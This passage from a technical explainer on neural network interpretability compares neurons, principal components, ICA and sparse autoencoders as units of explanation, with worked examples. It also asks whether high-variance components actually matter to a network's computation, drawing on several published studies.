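A has a variance of 2, so its connection to B adds 1 to their covariance, and $z$ subtracts 1, leaving zero. If everything is Gaussian, A and B are therefore independent, yet forcing A up by 1 still raises B by 0.5. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in most systems, but partial cancellation can easily make a strong connection look weak.

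### Neurons that interact only downstream

Two neurons can be independent and still have a joint effect on the output. Suppose A and B are each 1 or −1, with equal probability and independently of each other, and the output is their product:

$$y = AB$$

The covariance matrix of A and B is the identity, so PCA has no preferred direction. Neither neuron has any correlation with the output by itself. But raising A from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2 when B is 1 and lowers it by 2 when B is −1, so we can't describe what A does without mentioning B. A small network can compute this easily. For these values,

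$$AB = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-A-B) - 1$$

which takes two ReLU neurons. Transformers also multiply activations directly when attention compares one token's query with another's key.

Neurons can also be correlated without interacting. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and the output is $3A$. All of B's outgoing weights are zero, so changing B does nothing. But B still has a correlation of 0.8 with the output, and PC1 gives A and B equal weights if their variances are equal. Even if the output depends on both neurons, they may not interact. If the output is $A + B$, each neuron contributes the same amount whatever the other one does, even if their correlation is 0.99.

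### Interventions that would settle each claim

We can show that two neurons are statistically dependent without intervening on the network. A nonzero covariance in enough independent samples establishes dependence. If the covariance is zero, we can look for nonlinear relationships, for instance by testing whether one neuron's activation predicts the square of the other's.

Holding a suspected driver constant and measuring the covariance again tests for shared drive. For the neurons $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2 + x_3$ with independent inputs of variance 1, fixing $x_2$ reduces the covariance from 1 to 0. If instead $x_3 = -x_1$, fixing $x_2$ changes the covariance from 0 to −1, because the shared input had been cancelling the negative covariance between $x_1$ and $x_3$. The common cause can also be in the world, as when a whisker neuron and a fur neuron covary because cats have both.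 The right intervention is then to change the dataset to include images that show whiskers without fur and fur without whiskers.

To test whether one neuron directly affects another, researchers can change the first, hold any intermediate neurons fixed, and measure the second. This takes a few lines of code in an artificial network but is difficult in a brain. Light can activate neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. But as Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, a wide beam usually activates many neurons at once, and any of them could have caused the response.

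Random assignment is what makes such experiments informative. *Identification of interacting neural populations* explains that prediction, even of later activity from earlier activity, isn't evidence of cause unless confounding is very unlikely, as when a randomised procedure sets the values. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using light as an instrumental variable, a source of random variation that affects the second neuron only through the first. Let $L$ be the strength of the light, and let

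$$A = L + z + \varepsilon_A, \qquad B = z + \varepsilon_B$$

with all terms independent and of variance 1. An ordinary regression of B on A gives $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)/\mathrm{Var}(A) = 1/3$, although A has no effect on B. The instrumental estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,B)}{\mathrm{Cov}(L,A)} = \frac{0}{1} = 0$$

which is correct. In simulations of the fly brain, this method found the true connections but needed a great deal of data, because each neuron has so many possible targets. Using the known wiring diagram as a starting guess made it orders of magnitude more efficient.

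A joint effect requires changing both neurons, separately and together. Choose two values for each and compute

$$f(a_1,b_1) - f(a_1,b_0) - f(a_0,b_1) + f(a_0,b_0)$$

where $f$ is the average output with the two neurons set to those values. The result is 0 if the effects simply add up. For the product of A and B, with values of 1 and −1, it is 4. Changing one neuron at a time can miss a joint effect completely. If the output is the larger of A and B, and both are normally 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, while setting both to 0 removes the output. The formula gives −1.

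Whether two neurons interact can depend on how we measure the output. A language model gives every possible next token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If two neurons each add a fixed amount to one token's score, neither changes the other's effect on that score, but each generally changes the other's effect on the token's probability.

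## Are components better units of explanation than neurons?

Covariance doesn't show that neurons affect each other, but a principal component could still be more useful to study than a single neuron. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared the two in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They judged explanations by their completeness, meaning how true they are to what the network does, and by how easily people can understand them. They concluded that the most important principal components did better than the most important neurons on both measures.

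### Turning an axis into pictures

For each layer, they ran PCA on one activation vector per photograph, measured before the layer's nonlinear function. In layers with a grid of vectors, they used the vector at a random grid point, as they had for InceptionV1.

They visualized an axis by spacing points evenly between the lowest and highest values observed along it and finding the image patches whose activation vectors were closest to each point. This gives a strip of real image patches that runs from one end of the axis to the other. They argue that the more common method, showing the images that activate a neuron most, makes it harder to isolate the effect of one axis.

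### The variance and ablation tests

In AlexNet's layer fc1, which has 4,096 neurons, explaining 80% of the variance takes 42 PCs or the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance. The top PCs always explain at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, but a gap this large requires a great deal of covariance between neurons.

However, the count of 2,782 overstates how many neurons we need, because it ignores how well one neuron's activation can predict the others'. Suppose a layer has 42 groups of 100 identical neurons, with equal variances and no correlation between groups. Reaching 80% of the variance takes 34 PCs, or 3,360 neurons if we count only each neuron's own variance. But with one neuron from each of 34 groups, we could reconstruct exactly as much as with the 34 PCs.

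Measuring activations before the ReLU also means that some of the variance the PCs explain may never reach the next layer. A neuron whose value varies between −10 and −1 adds to the variance, but the ReLU turns all of those values into zero.

In their ablation test, Dey and colleagues removed PCs or neurons cumulatively, starting with those with the highest variance, and measured how accurately AlexNet still classified images. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed PCs than when they removed neurons. This is evidence that the network uses the high-variance PCs, but the comparison again favours PCs by construction. In fc1, the top 42 PCs hold 80% of the variance, as do the top 2,782 neurons. If those neurons have similar variances, 42 of them hold only about 1.2%. Removing PCs would therefore reduce accuracy faster even if all variance mattered equally. Comparing accuracy after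 removing equal amounts of variance would be fairer.

### The test with people

In the third test, 22 people saw two strips of images for each axis, one in the right order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. Their average accuracy was higher for PCs than for neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

This supports the claim that people can see a steady change along a PC, but it doesn't show that they can name what is changing or that only one thing changes. A strip that runs from small striped objects to large plain ones is easy to put in order, even though both size and pattern change along it.

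The way the strips are made also helps axes with high variance. Let $h$ be a patch's centred activation vector, and let the target lie at distance $t$ from the mean along a unit axis $v$. The squared distance between them is

$$\|h - t\,v\|^2 = (h^\top v - t)^2 + \|h_\perp\|^2$$

where $h_\perp$ is the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$. Only the first term has anything to do with the axis. Each of the top 42 PCs in fc1 has 1.9% of the variance on average, while each of the top 2,782 neurons has 0.03%. For a typical neuron, the second term can dominate the search, so similar patches may turn up at every point along the axis. The strip would then look disordered even if the neuron responded to one clear pattern.

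Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used a display that suits neurons better. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Each unit was either a neuron or a direction learned with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which rebuilds activations from directions and amounts that can't be negative. The researchers recruited 481 people across three experiments.

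| Network | Correct, neurons | Correct, learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed just by noticing that one set showed monkeys and the other didn't. Matching the categories of the two sets made this harder, and the advantage of the learned directions grew. Colin and colleagues write that the matching only partly solved the problem.

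Neurons therefore do worse than NMF directions even when people see the images that activate them most. But NMF directions aren't principal components and don't have to be perpendicular, so this evidence is stronger against neurons than for PCA.

Dey and colleagues limit their conclusion to networks like AlexNet. They consider PCA far from ideal because it describes a curved cloud of activations with straight axes. They suggest sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a next step.

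### The angle that PCA missed

Dey and colleagues had already exposed a weakness of PCA in their 2020 workshop study. They built an artificial layer of 28 edge detectors that differed in the spacing of the stripes they preferred, the angle of the stripes, and which side of an edge was dark. They then tested which methods would recover these three properties from the activations alone.

PCA found the spacing and the dark side but missed the angle, with either three or six components. Independent component analysis (ICA), which doesn't require perpendicular directions, found all three. In the first layer of InceptionV1, ICA found all seven expected properties, while PCA with 16 components missed two. The researchers judged success by looking at images generated along each axis, and warned that people tend to see what they are looking for.

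The ICA software used normally begins by reducing the data to as many top PCs as there are ICA components. If it did so here, the three ICA directions lie in the space spanned by PC1, PC2 and PC3, so PCA kept the information about the angle, but none of its axes lined up with the angle.

Both studies appear in Dey's (2021) thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*. Dey credits a much better visualization method for the move from two layers of InceptionV1 to every layer of AlexNet. The new images don't remove the limitation, because the PCs themselves are the same.

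### Two features and two PCs that mix them

Dey and colleagues suggested that PCA missed the angle because its components must be perpendicular. The components' scores must also be uncorrelated. A network's features don't have to meet either condition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and represents two features of an image, fur and stripes. Each feature has a direction of length 1:

$$d_{\text{fur}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_{\text{stripes}} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

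The activation vector is $h = f\,d_{\text{fur}} + s\,d_{\text{stripes}}$, where the amounts $f$ and $s$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance matrix is

$$C = d_{\text{fur}}d_{\text{fur}}^\top + d_{\text{stripes}}d_{\text{stripes}}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. PC1 is $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$ and PC2 is $(1, -2)/\sqrt5$, which give the scores

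$$\text{PC1: } 0.89\,(f + s), \qquad \text{PC2: } 0.45\,(f - s)$$

Both PCs mix fur and stripes in equal parts. PC1 explains 80% of the variance, but a high score could mean fur, stripes or some of each. Neuron B is a better unit in this case because its activation is $0.8\,s$, which depends on stripes alone.

PCA can't avoid this, because the covariance matrix doesn't determine the features. Put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$, so that $C = DD^\top$. For any rotation $Q$,

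$$(DQ)(DQ)^\top = D\,QQ^\top D^\top = DD^\top = C$$

so infinitely many pairs of features would produce the same covariance matrix. PCA chooses the perpendicular pair, whether or not the network uses it.

When features aren't perpendicular, the direction that adds a feature to the activations also differs from the direction that measures it. Adding fur means moving along $(1, 0)$, but the score on $(1, 0)$ is $f + 0.6\,s$, which includes some stripes. To measure fur alone, we need the weights $(1, -0.75)$, which cancel the stripes. A PC uses the same direction to add and to measure, which works only if the features are perpendicular.

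This mixing also appears in practice. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), the tenth PC of a physics model's activations combined two properties of the data, clean and auxiliary activity. An SAE learned separate features for them.

### How independent component analysis separates them

ICA starts from PCA and divides each component's scores by their standard deviation, which makes the variance 1 in every direction. This step, called whitening, uses all the information in the covariance matrix. ICA then rotates the axes to make the scores along them as non-Gaussian as possible.

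This works because a sum of independent quantities usually looks more Gaussian than the quantities themselves. Suppose each feature is absent (0) on 90% of images and has a value of about 3.16 or −3.16 on 5% each, so that its variance is 1. A common measure of the departure from a Gaussian is the excess kurtosis:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{average of } x^4}{(\text{average of } x^2)^2} - 3$$

for a quantity $x$ with mean 0. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 7 for each of these features. After whitening, the PC scores are $(f+s)/\sqrt2$ and $(f-s)/\sqrt2$, and their excess kurtosis is only 3.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises it back to 7 and recovers fur and stripes separately, apart from their order and signs. If both features were Gaussian, every rotation would look the same and ICA would fail too.

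We can't use explained variance to decide which description to prefer. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) applied PCA and ICA to data made from a few sparse factors. Four components from either method were enough to reconstruct every example, but the ICA components were easier to interpret.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to the residual streams and token embeddings of three small language models. Liu and Han first scaled every activation vector to the same length, because extreme activations often kept ICA from converging. With a million tokens from GPT-2 Small, this scaling raised the number of layers where ICA met their strictest standard from 2 to 8 out of 12.

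They then picked 150 components at random, and annotators confidently labeled 127 of them. One component in GPT-2 responds to the word "after". Its score was −22.4 on that word in a sentence about playing after finishing homework, and −1.0 when they replaced "after" with "when". The labels show that many ICA directions are understandable, but the annotators didn't label a matching set of PCs. The direct evidence against PCA comes from sparse probing, which measures how well a few components predict a concept. Liu and Han report that ICA consistently did better than PCA on this test.

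### When features do have perpendicular directions

PCA can find features under the right conditions. Suppose two features have unit directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ and amounts with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $c$. If the directions are perpendicular,

$$C\,d_1 = \sigma_1^2\,d_1 + c\,d_2$$

so $d_1$ is a principal component if the amounts are uncorrelated ($c = 0$). The variances must also differ, because PCA may return any mixture of two tied directions.

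*Transformers learn factored representations* tested whether networks arrange their activations this way. The researchers generated sequences from five independent hidden processes. They combined the five outputs into a single token at each step, so nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. Tracking all the combinations together would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take two per process, or 10 in total.

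In a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 120 coordinates, explaining 95% of the variance took about 100 components before training and 11 afterwards. Larger models, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

Here the explained variance supports a claim about what the network represents, because the researchers had worked out in advance how many components each possible representation would need. The joint representation should have needed 135 to reach 95% of the variance. Nobody knows the hidden processes behind real text, so a count of 11 there would not support a similar claim.

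Plain PCA of the activations doesn't necessarily give each process its own components. Three of the five processes had identical statistics, and the other two also matched each other, which makes near-ties between eigenvalues likely. To find the directions for one process, the researchers varied its outputs while holding those of the other four fixed, subtracted the mean for each fixed setting, and ran PCA on the combined results. The five processes needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so their subspaces overlapped slightly and were only approximately perpendicular.

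In this network, the unit of explanation is a plane, one for each process. The axes within a plane have no special meaning, and neither PCs nor neurons would reveal the planes unless someone knew which processes to vary. In a second experiment, each process depended on the ones before it. The network again used about 10 dimensions, but the states of the processes now covaried, so PCA of ordinary activations could mix the planes even if they were exactly perpendicular.

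### More features than neurons

Like PCA, ICA can't find more than $N$ directions in a layer of $N$ neurons, because it only rotates the whitened components. Neither method can therefore find every feature if there are more features than neurons.

Three features in a layer of two neurons are enough to show the problem. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

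Suppose each input contains exactly one feature, with a strength of 1, and the three features are equally common. A plot of the activations shows three separate points, but the variance is 0.5 in every direction. PCA therefore has no preferred axes, and the two it returns can't match all three features.

No other weighted sum can solve this either. To measure feature 1 alone, the weights $r$ would have to satisfy $r^\top d_1 = 1$ and $r^\top d_2 = r^\top d_3 = 0$, so the three results would add up to 1. But they must add up to zero, because $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$.

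An SAE gets around this with a nonlinear function. The score along $d_1$ is 1 when feature 1 is present and −0.5 when either of the others is. A ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, so the three quantities

$$z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_k^\top h)$$

identify the feature correctly every time, and $z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + z_3d_3$ rebuilds the activation vector exactly.

This depends on features being rare. If features 1 and 2 appear together, their vectors add up to $(0.5, 0.87)$. The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the SAE finds the right two features but gives each only half its true value. In a layer with thousands of neurons, directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so a few features can appear together with less interference.

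Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need perpendicular directions or uncorrelated amounts, but it assumes that only a few of its directions are present in each activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that a principal component has a positive score for everything on one side of the centre, whereas a sparse feature is active only beyond a threshold.

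SAEs' assumptions can also fail. Extreme activations can make an SAE divide PC1 among its features arbitrarily, and some things a network represents aren't rare. In the transformers trained on five hidden processes, every token carries information about all five, and the activations spread across each plane. *Transformers learn factored representations* suggests that such planes may help explain why some SAE features are active on a large share of inputs.

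## Does a component with more variance matter more to the network?

Researchers who describe a layer by its first few components usually assume that the network relies on those components most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a linking assumption, because it links how much of the activity a signal explains to how important the signal is. PCA can't test this assumption, because the covariance matrix describes a layer's activations but not the weights that later layers apply to them.

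### What a later layer receives

Suppose a neuron in the next layer multiplies the current layer's centred activations $h$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results. Because the scores on different components are uncorrelated, the variance of this sum splits neatly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w^\top h) = w^\top C w = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w^\top v_i)^2$$

Component $i$ contributes variance to the neuron's input equal to its eigenvalue times the squared dot product of the neuron's input weights $w$ and $v_i$. A component with little variance can therefore contribute most of the input variance if the weights along it are large enough.

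Take the two neurons with eigenvalues 8 and 2 again, and let the next layer compute $3A - 2B$.

| Component | Share of the layer's variance | Squared overlap with $w$ | Variance in the output | Share of the output's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 80% | 0.5 | 4 | 14% |
| PC2 | 20% | 12.5 | 25 | 86% |

Suppose the network classifies an input as "yes" whenever this output is above its mean, and the activations are Gaussian. The PC2 score alone then predicts the classification correctly 88% of the time, while the PC1 score alone does so 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the next layer computed $A - B$ instead, PC1 would have no effect on the output.

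When many neurons receive input from the layer, with their weights in the rows of a matrix $W$, component $i$ contributes $\lambda_i\|Wv_i\|^2$ to the total variance of their pre-activations. If the weights were random and there were many of them, $\|Wv_i\|^2$ would be nearly the same for every component, and ranking components by variance would also rank them by importance. Training changes the weights, so $\|Wv_i\|^2$ can vary between components and the two rankings can differ.

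Variance can change without changing what the network computes, for example when we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights.

*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) compares networks trained on a task modelled on cycling, with either small or large output weights. Each network's output was a weighted sum of its activity. The first two components predicted 99% of the output's variance when the output weights were small, but only 0.5% when they were large. Large weights can produce the output from a small amount of activity, so the top components can consist mostly of other activity.

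### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute two unrelated features of the same input, each with its own output. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry in the list. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which no weighted sum of the entries can compute. The trained networks computed both features perfectly, including on inputs that were not in the training data.

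In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%, although each determined one output. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. The hard feature appeared on PC3 and moved one component later with each easy feature the researchers added to the task, reaching PC6 with four easy features.

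The hard feature's small share of the variance doesn't make it difficult for the network to use. For a feature present in half the inputs, the variance it explains is $\frac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the average activation vectors with and without the feature. A tenfold difference in variance is therefore only about a threefold difference in the distance between those averages, which the output weights can make up for. Lampinen and colleagues also moved activations along each feature's $\Delta$. This could reverse the network's answer about either feature on every input without changing its answer about the other, and the hard feature required a smaller move.

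They found two causes of the gap:

- **Learning order.** The networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had more variance.
- **Several ways to encode a nonlinear feature.** A network can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking for "X or Y, but not both", or by checking for "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately. These methods produce different intermediate activations, so the variance that comes from computing the feature can be spread over several directions.

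To measure the second effect, they counted all the variance that any pattern of the four relevant inputs could explain. The gap stayed large when the network had learned both features together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance. This count favors the hard feature because it includes any trace of those four inputs, whether or not the network uses it.

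Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, partly because variance depends on how often a feature is present. A feature present in a fraction $f$ of inputs explains a variance of $f(1-f)\|\Delta\|^2$, so a feature present in 10% of inputs explains only 36% as much variance as one present in half of them, if $\Delta$ has the same length for both.

The bias towards easy features isn't universal. When image networks with shortcut connections between layers classified single objects, shape explained more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour faster. Some combinations of dropout and training algorithm also reversed the bias in small networks. A low share of the variance is therefore not a reliable sign that a feature is difficult, just as it isn't a reliable sign that it's unimportant.

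### What the top components miss on harder data

In one of the two-feature networks, keeping only the top two components preserved the easy feature perfectly. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four components. If a test needed only the easy feature, two components would seem to describe the layer completely.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found a similar problem in small transformers. They trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets and tested whether the models could predict the right closing bracket. They then simplified the second attention layer by projecting its queries and keys onto their top few singular directions, computed from training strings.

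With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training data. On new structures, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. An eight-direction version also failed on some strings that were nested more deeply than any in training, although the original handled them correctly. The top directions seemed to capture coarse properties, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but to lose finer distinctions that the harder strings required.

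In larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code, simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but there was no clear drop on Java code with deeper nesting. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Keeping only 16 of one head's 64 directions reduced agreement on such names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

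Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that the top directions depend on the data used to find them, so including harder examples might narrow it. The other is that a feature important on hard examples may have low variance even when those examples are included, as in the two-feature networks. Testing a simplified model only on familiar data therefore can't show that the discarded components don't matter.

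### Computing with encrypted numbers

In principle, a component's variance can be unrelated to its role in the network's computation. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simple scheme for addition illustrates the idea. We can hide the numbers 20 and 30 by adding the secret random numbers 57 and 81 to them and keeping only the last two digits, which gives 77 and 11. A computer that sees only these results can add them to get 88. Anyone who knows the secret numbers can subtract their sum, 138, to get −50, then add 100 because the scale wraps around at 100. This gives the right answer, 50.

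If the secret numbers are uniformly random and new each time, the encrypted values are independent of the originals. No component of the encrypted values, however much variance it explained, would reveal which numbers the computer was adding. Fully homomorphic encryption allows far more complicated calculations on encrypted values.

This shows that a network could work this way, but gives little reason to expect that trained networks do. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and networks towards simpler representations.

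### Directions that separate true from false

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much activations vary along a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements, half of them true and half false, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. For each kind of statement, they trained a linear classifier to tell true from false and used its weights as the "truth direction". They compared the variance along this direction with the variance along the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it.

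| Kind of statement, layer 25 of 32 | Truth direction | Highest-variance perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| A city is not in a country | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| How many of two cities are in a country | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Sum with one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
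| Sum with three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

For statements that join two facts, the truth direction has more variance than any direction perpendicular to it, so PCA would probably reveal it. For sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, another direction has 32 times as much variance as the truth direction, so a plot of the top components could easily fail to show the difference between correct and incorrect sums, even though the classifier separates them well.

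The single-operation sums are the clearest case of a low-variance direction that holds useful information. The low figures for harder statements need a different interpretation. For sums with three operations, the activations for correct and incorrect sums are heavily mixed, so there may be no good truth direction to find. For statements with five cities, the classifier ranks a random true statement above a random false one 82% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for simple facts.

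Even 1% is about 40 times the variance of an average direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Poulis and colleagues also didn't study the model's own answers, so their results don't show whether the model uses these directions. Finding out whether a direction with 1% of the variance matters to the output would take an intervention. The results are still good evidence that variance is an unreliable guide to where information is.

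### Evidence that the top components do matter

*Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (Harley, Stinis and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence both for and against the idea that components with more variance matter more. The researchers standardised the activations after each of the eight blocks of ResNet-18, an image classifier. They then projected the activations onto different numbers of the components with the most variance and trained three simple classifiers on the results.

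In most of the later blocks, the two or three components with the most variance were enough to reach 90% of the network's accuracy, although they had only 20% to 40% of the variance. Ranking components by variance therefore identified the useful ones, but their share of the variance understated how much they mattered for classifying the images. A common rule such as "keep 90% of the variance" would have kept far more components than were needed to reach that accuracy.

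In the earlier blocks, by contrast, two of the classifiers, which compare an image with similar images or with the average of each class, gained nothing after about 100 components. The third, a support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between classes, kept improving as low-variance components were added, so those components contained information about the classes and not just noise. All three classifiers were separate from ResNet-18, however, and ResNet-18 may not use the information they can extract.

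Removing components from the network itself is a more direct test, and removing the top ones often does the most damage. In AlexNet, accuracy fell quickly when researchers removed high-variance components, and in language models, the top 39% of an attention output's components were enough to recover 99% of the loss. This pattern is common because, by the readout formula, replacing component $i$ with its mean changes the next layer's inputs by an average squared amount of $\lambda_i\|Wv_i\|^2$. Replacing the components with the largest eigenvalues therefore changes those inputs the most, unless the weights strongly favour low-variance directions.

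Salfati (2026) argues in *Variance Is Not Importance* against using variance to judge how much a component matters to the network. He projected GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its top components and measured the model's perplexity.

| Components kept, out of 768 | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
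| 768 | 100% | 47 |

These results show that a network can need the last 5% of its activation variance. In GPT-2, much of the variance comes from the extreme activations at the first token, so the last 5% can include most of the differences between ordinary words.

Salfati also defines the importance of a direction as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it, which is the readout formula in words. To measure sensitivity, he added the same amount of noise along each component separately and found that the effect on predictions was about equal for all of them. He concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is equal, importance is proportional to variance, so by his definition the top components are the most important. Both can be true if the top components matter most individually and the hundreds of smaller ones matter a great deal together.

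The damage from removing a component also doesn't show what that component contributes. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, at certain layers, removing the top component changed the format of a model's response more than its content, for example by making the model answer directly. The second and third components had more to do with drawing a conclusion from the reasoning.

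Interventions can also miss important directions if researchers use PCA to choose which ones to remove. The experiment can confirm that the chosen directions matter, but it doesn't test the rest. Lampinen and colleagues add that ignoring variance would be no better. In their two-feature network, the outputs depend on only two directions of the last hidden layer, so a method that weighted every direction equally would mostly describe activity that doesn't affect the outputs.

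### Weighing directions by their effect

Researchers who know which concept they are looking for can use labelled examples to find a direction for it. Barez and colleagues report that PCA generally does worse than such simple supervised methods. In recent benchmarks, PCA also did worse than sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, although it did better in some tests of locating where a model represents something.

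One can combine a direction's variance with its effect on later layers without using labels. The readout formula does this for a weighted sum. For a nonlinear network, the output's gradient replaces $w$. The gradient gives how much the output changes for a small change in each neuron, and it generally differs between inputs.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, developed a method of this kind. It starts at the last layer and works backwards. For each earlier layer:

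1. Run PCA on the activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.
2. For every input, calculate how much each feature of the next layer changes with a small change along each rescaled direction.
3. Apply the SVD to all these slopes together. The resulting directions are ordered by their effect on the next layer.
4. Drop the directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

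In the two-neuron example, the output $3A - 2B$ has a slope of 2 along the rescaled PC1 and 5 along the rescaled PC2. The squares of these slopes are 4 and 25, which match the contributions in the table. The method combines the two components into the single feature $3A - 2B$ and drops the perpendicular direction because it has no effect on the output. PCA would keep both components and rank PC1 first, even though PC1 contributes less to the output.

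Bushnaq and colleagues tested the new method on small transformers that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. Across five trained models, they found about 14 principal components in the middle layer that seemed irrelevant to the rest of the computation, while the new method left only three. However, its features were not consistently easier to interpret than principal components.

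The method did better on small image classifiers. In each layer, it found a single direction that accounted for most of the separation between animals and vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several components. When the researchers set the activation along that direction to the right value for each image's true category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

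In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and position explained about 97% of their variance. Most of the other directions the researchers examined were hard to interpret, and PCA gave very similar results. In some layers, the connections between features in neighbouring layers were somewhat sparser than with PCA, but the improvement was small and inconsistent.

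Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed on language models because, like PCA and ICA, it assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions.
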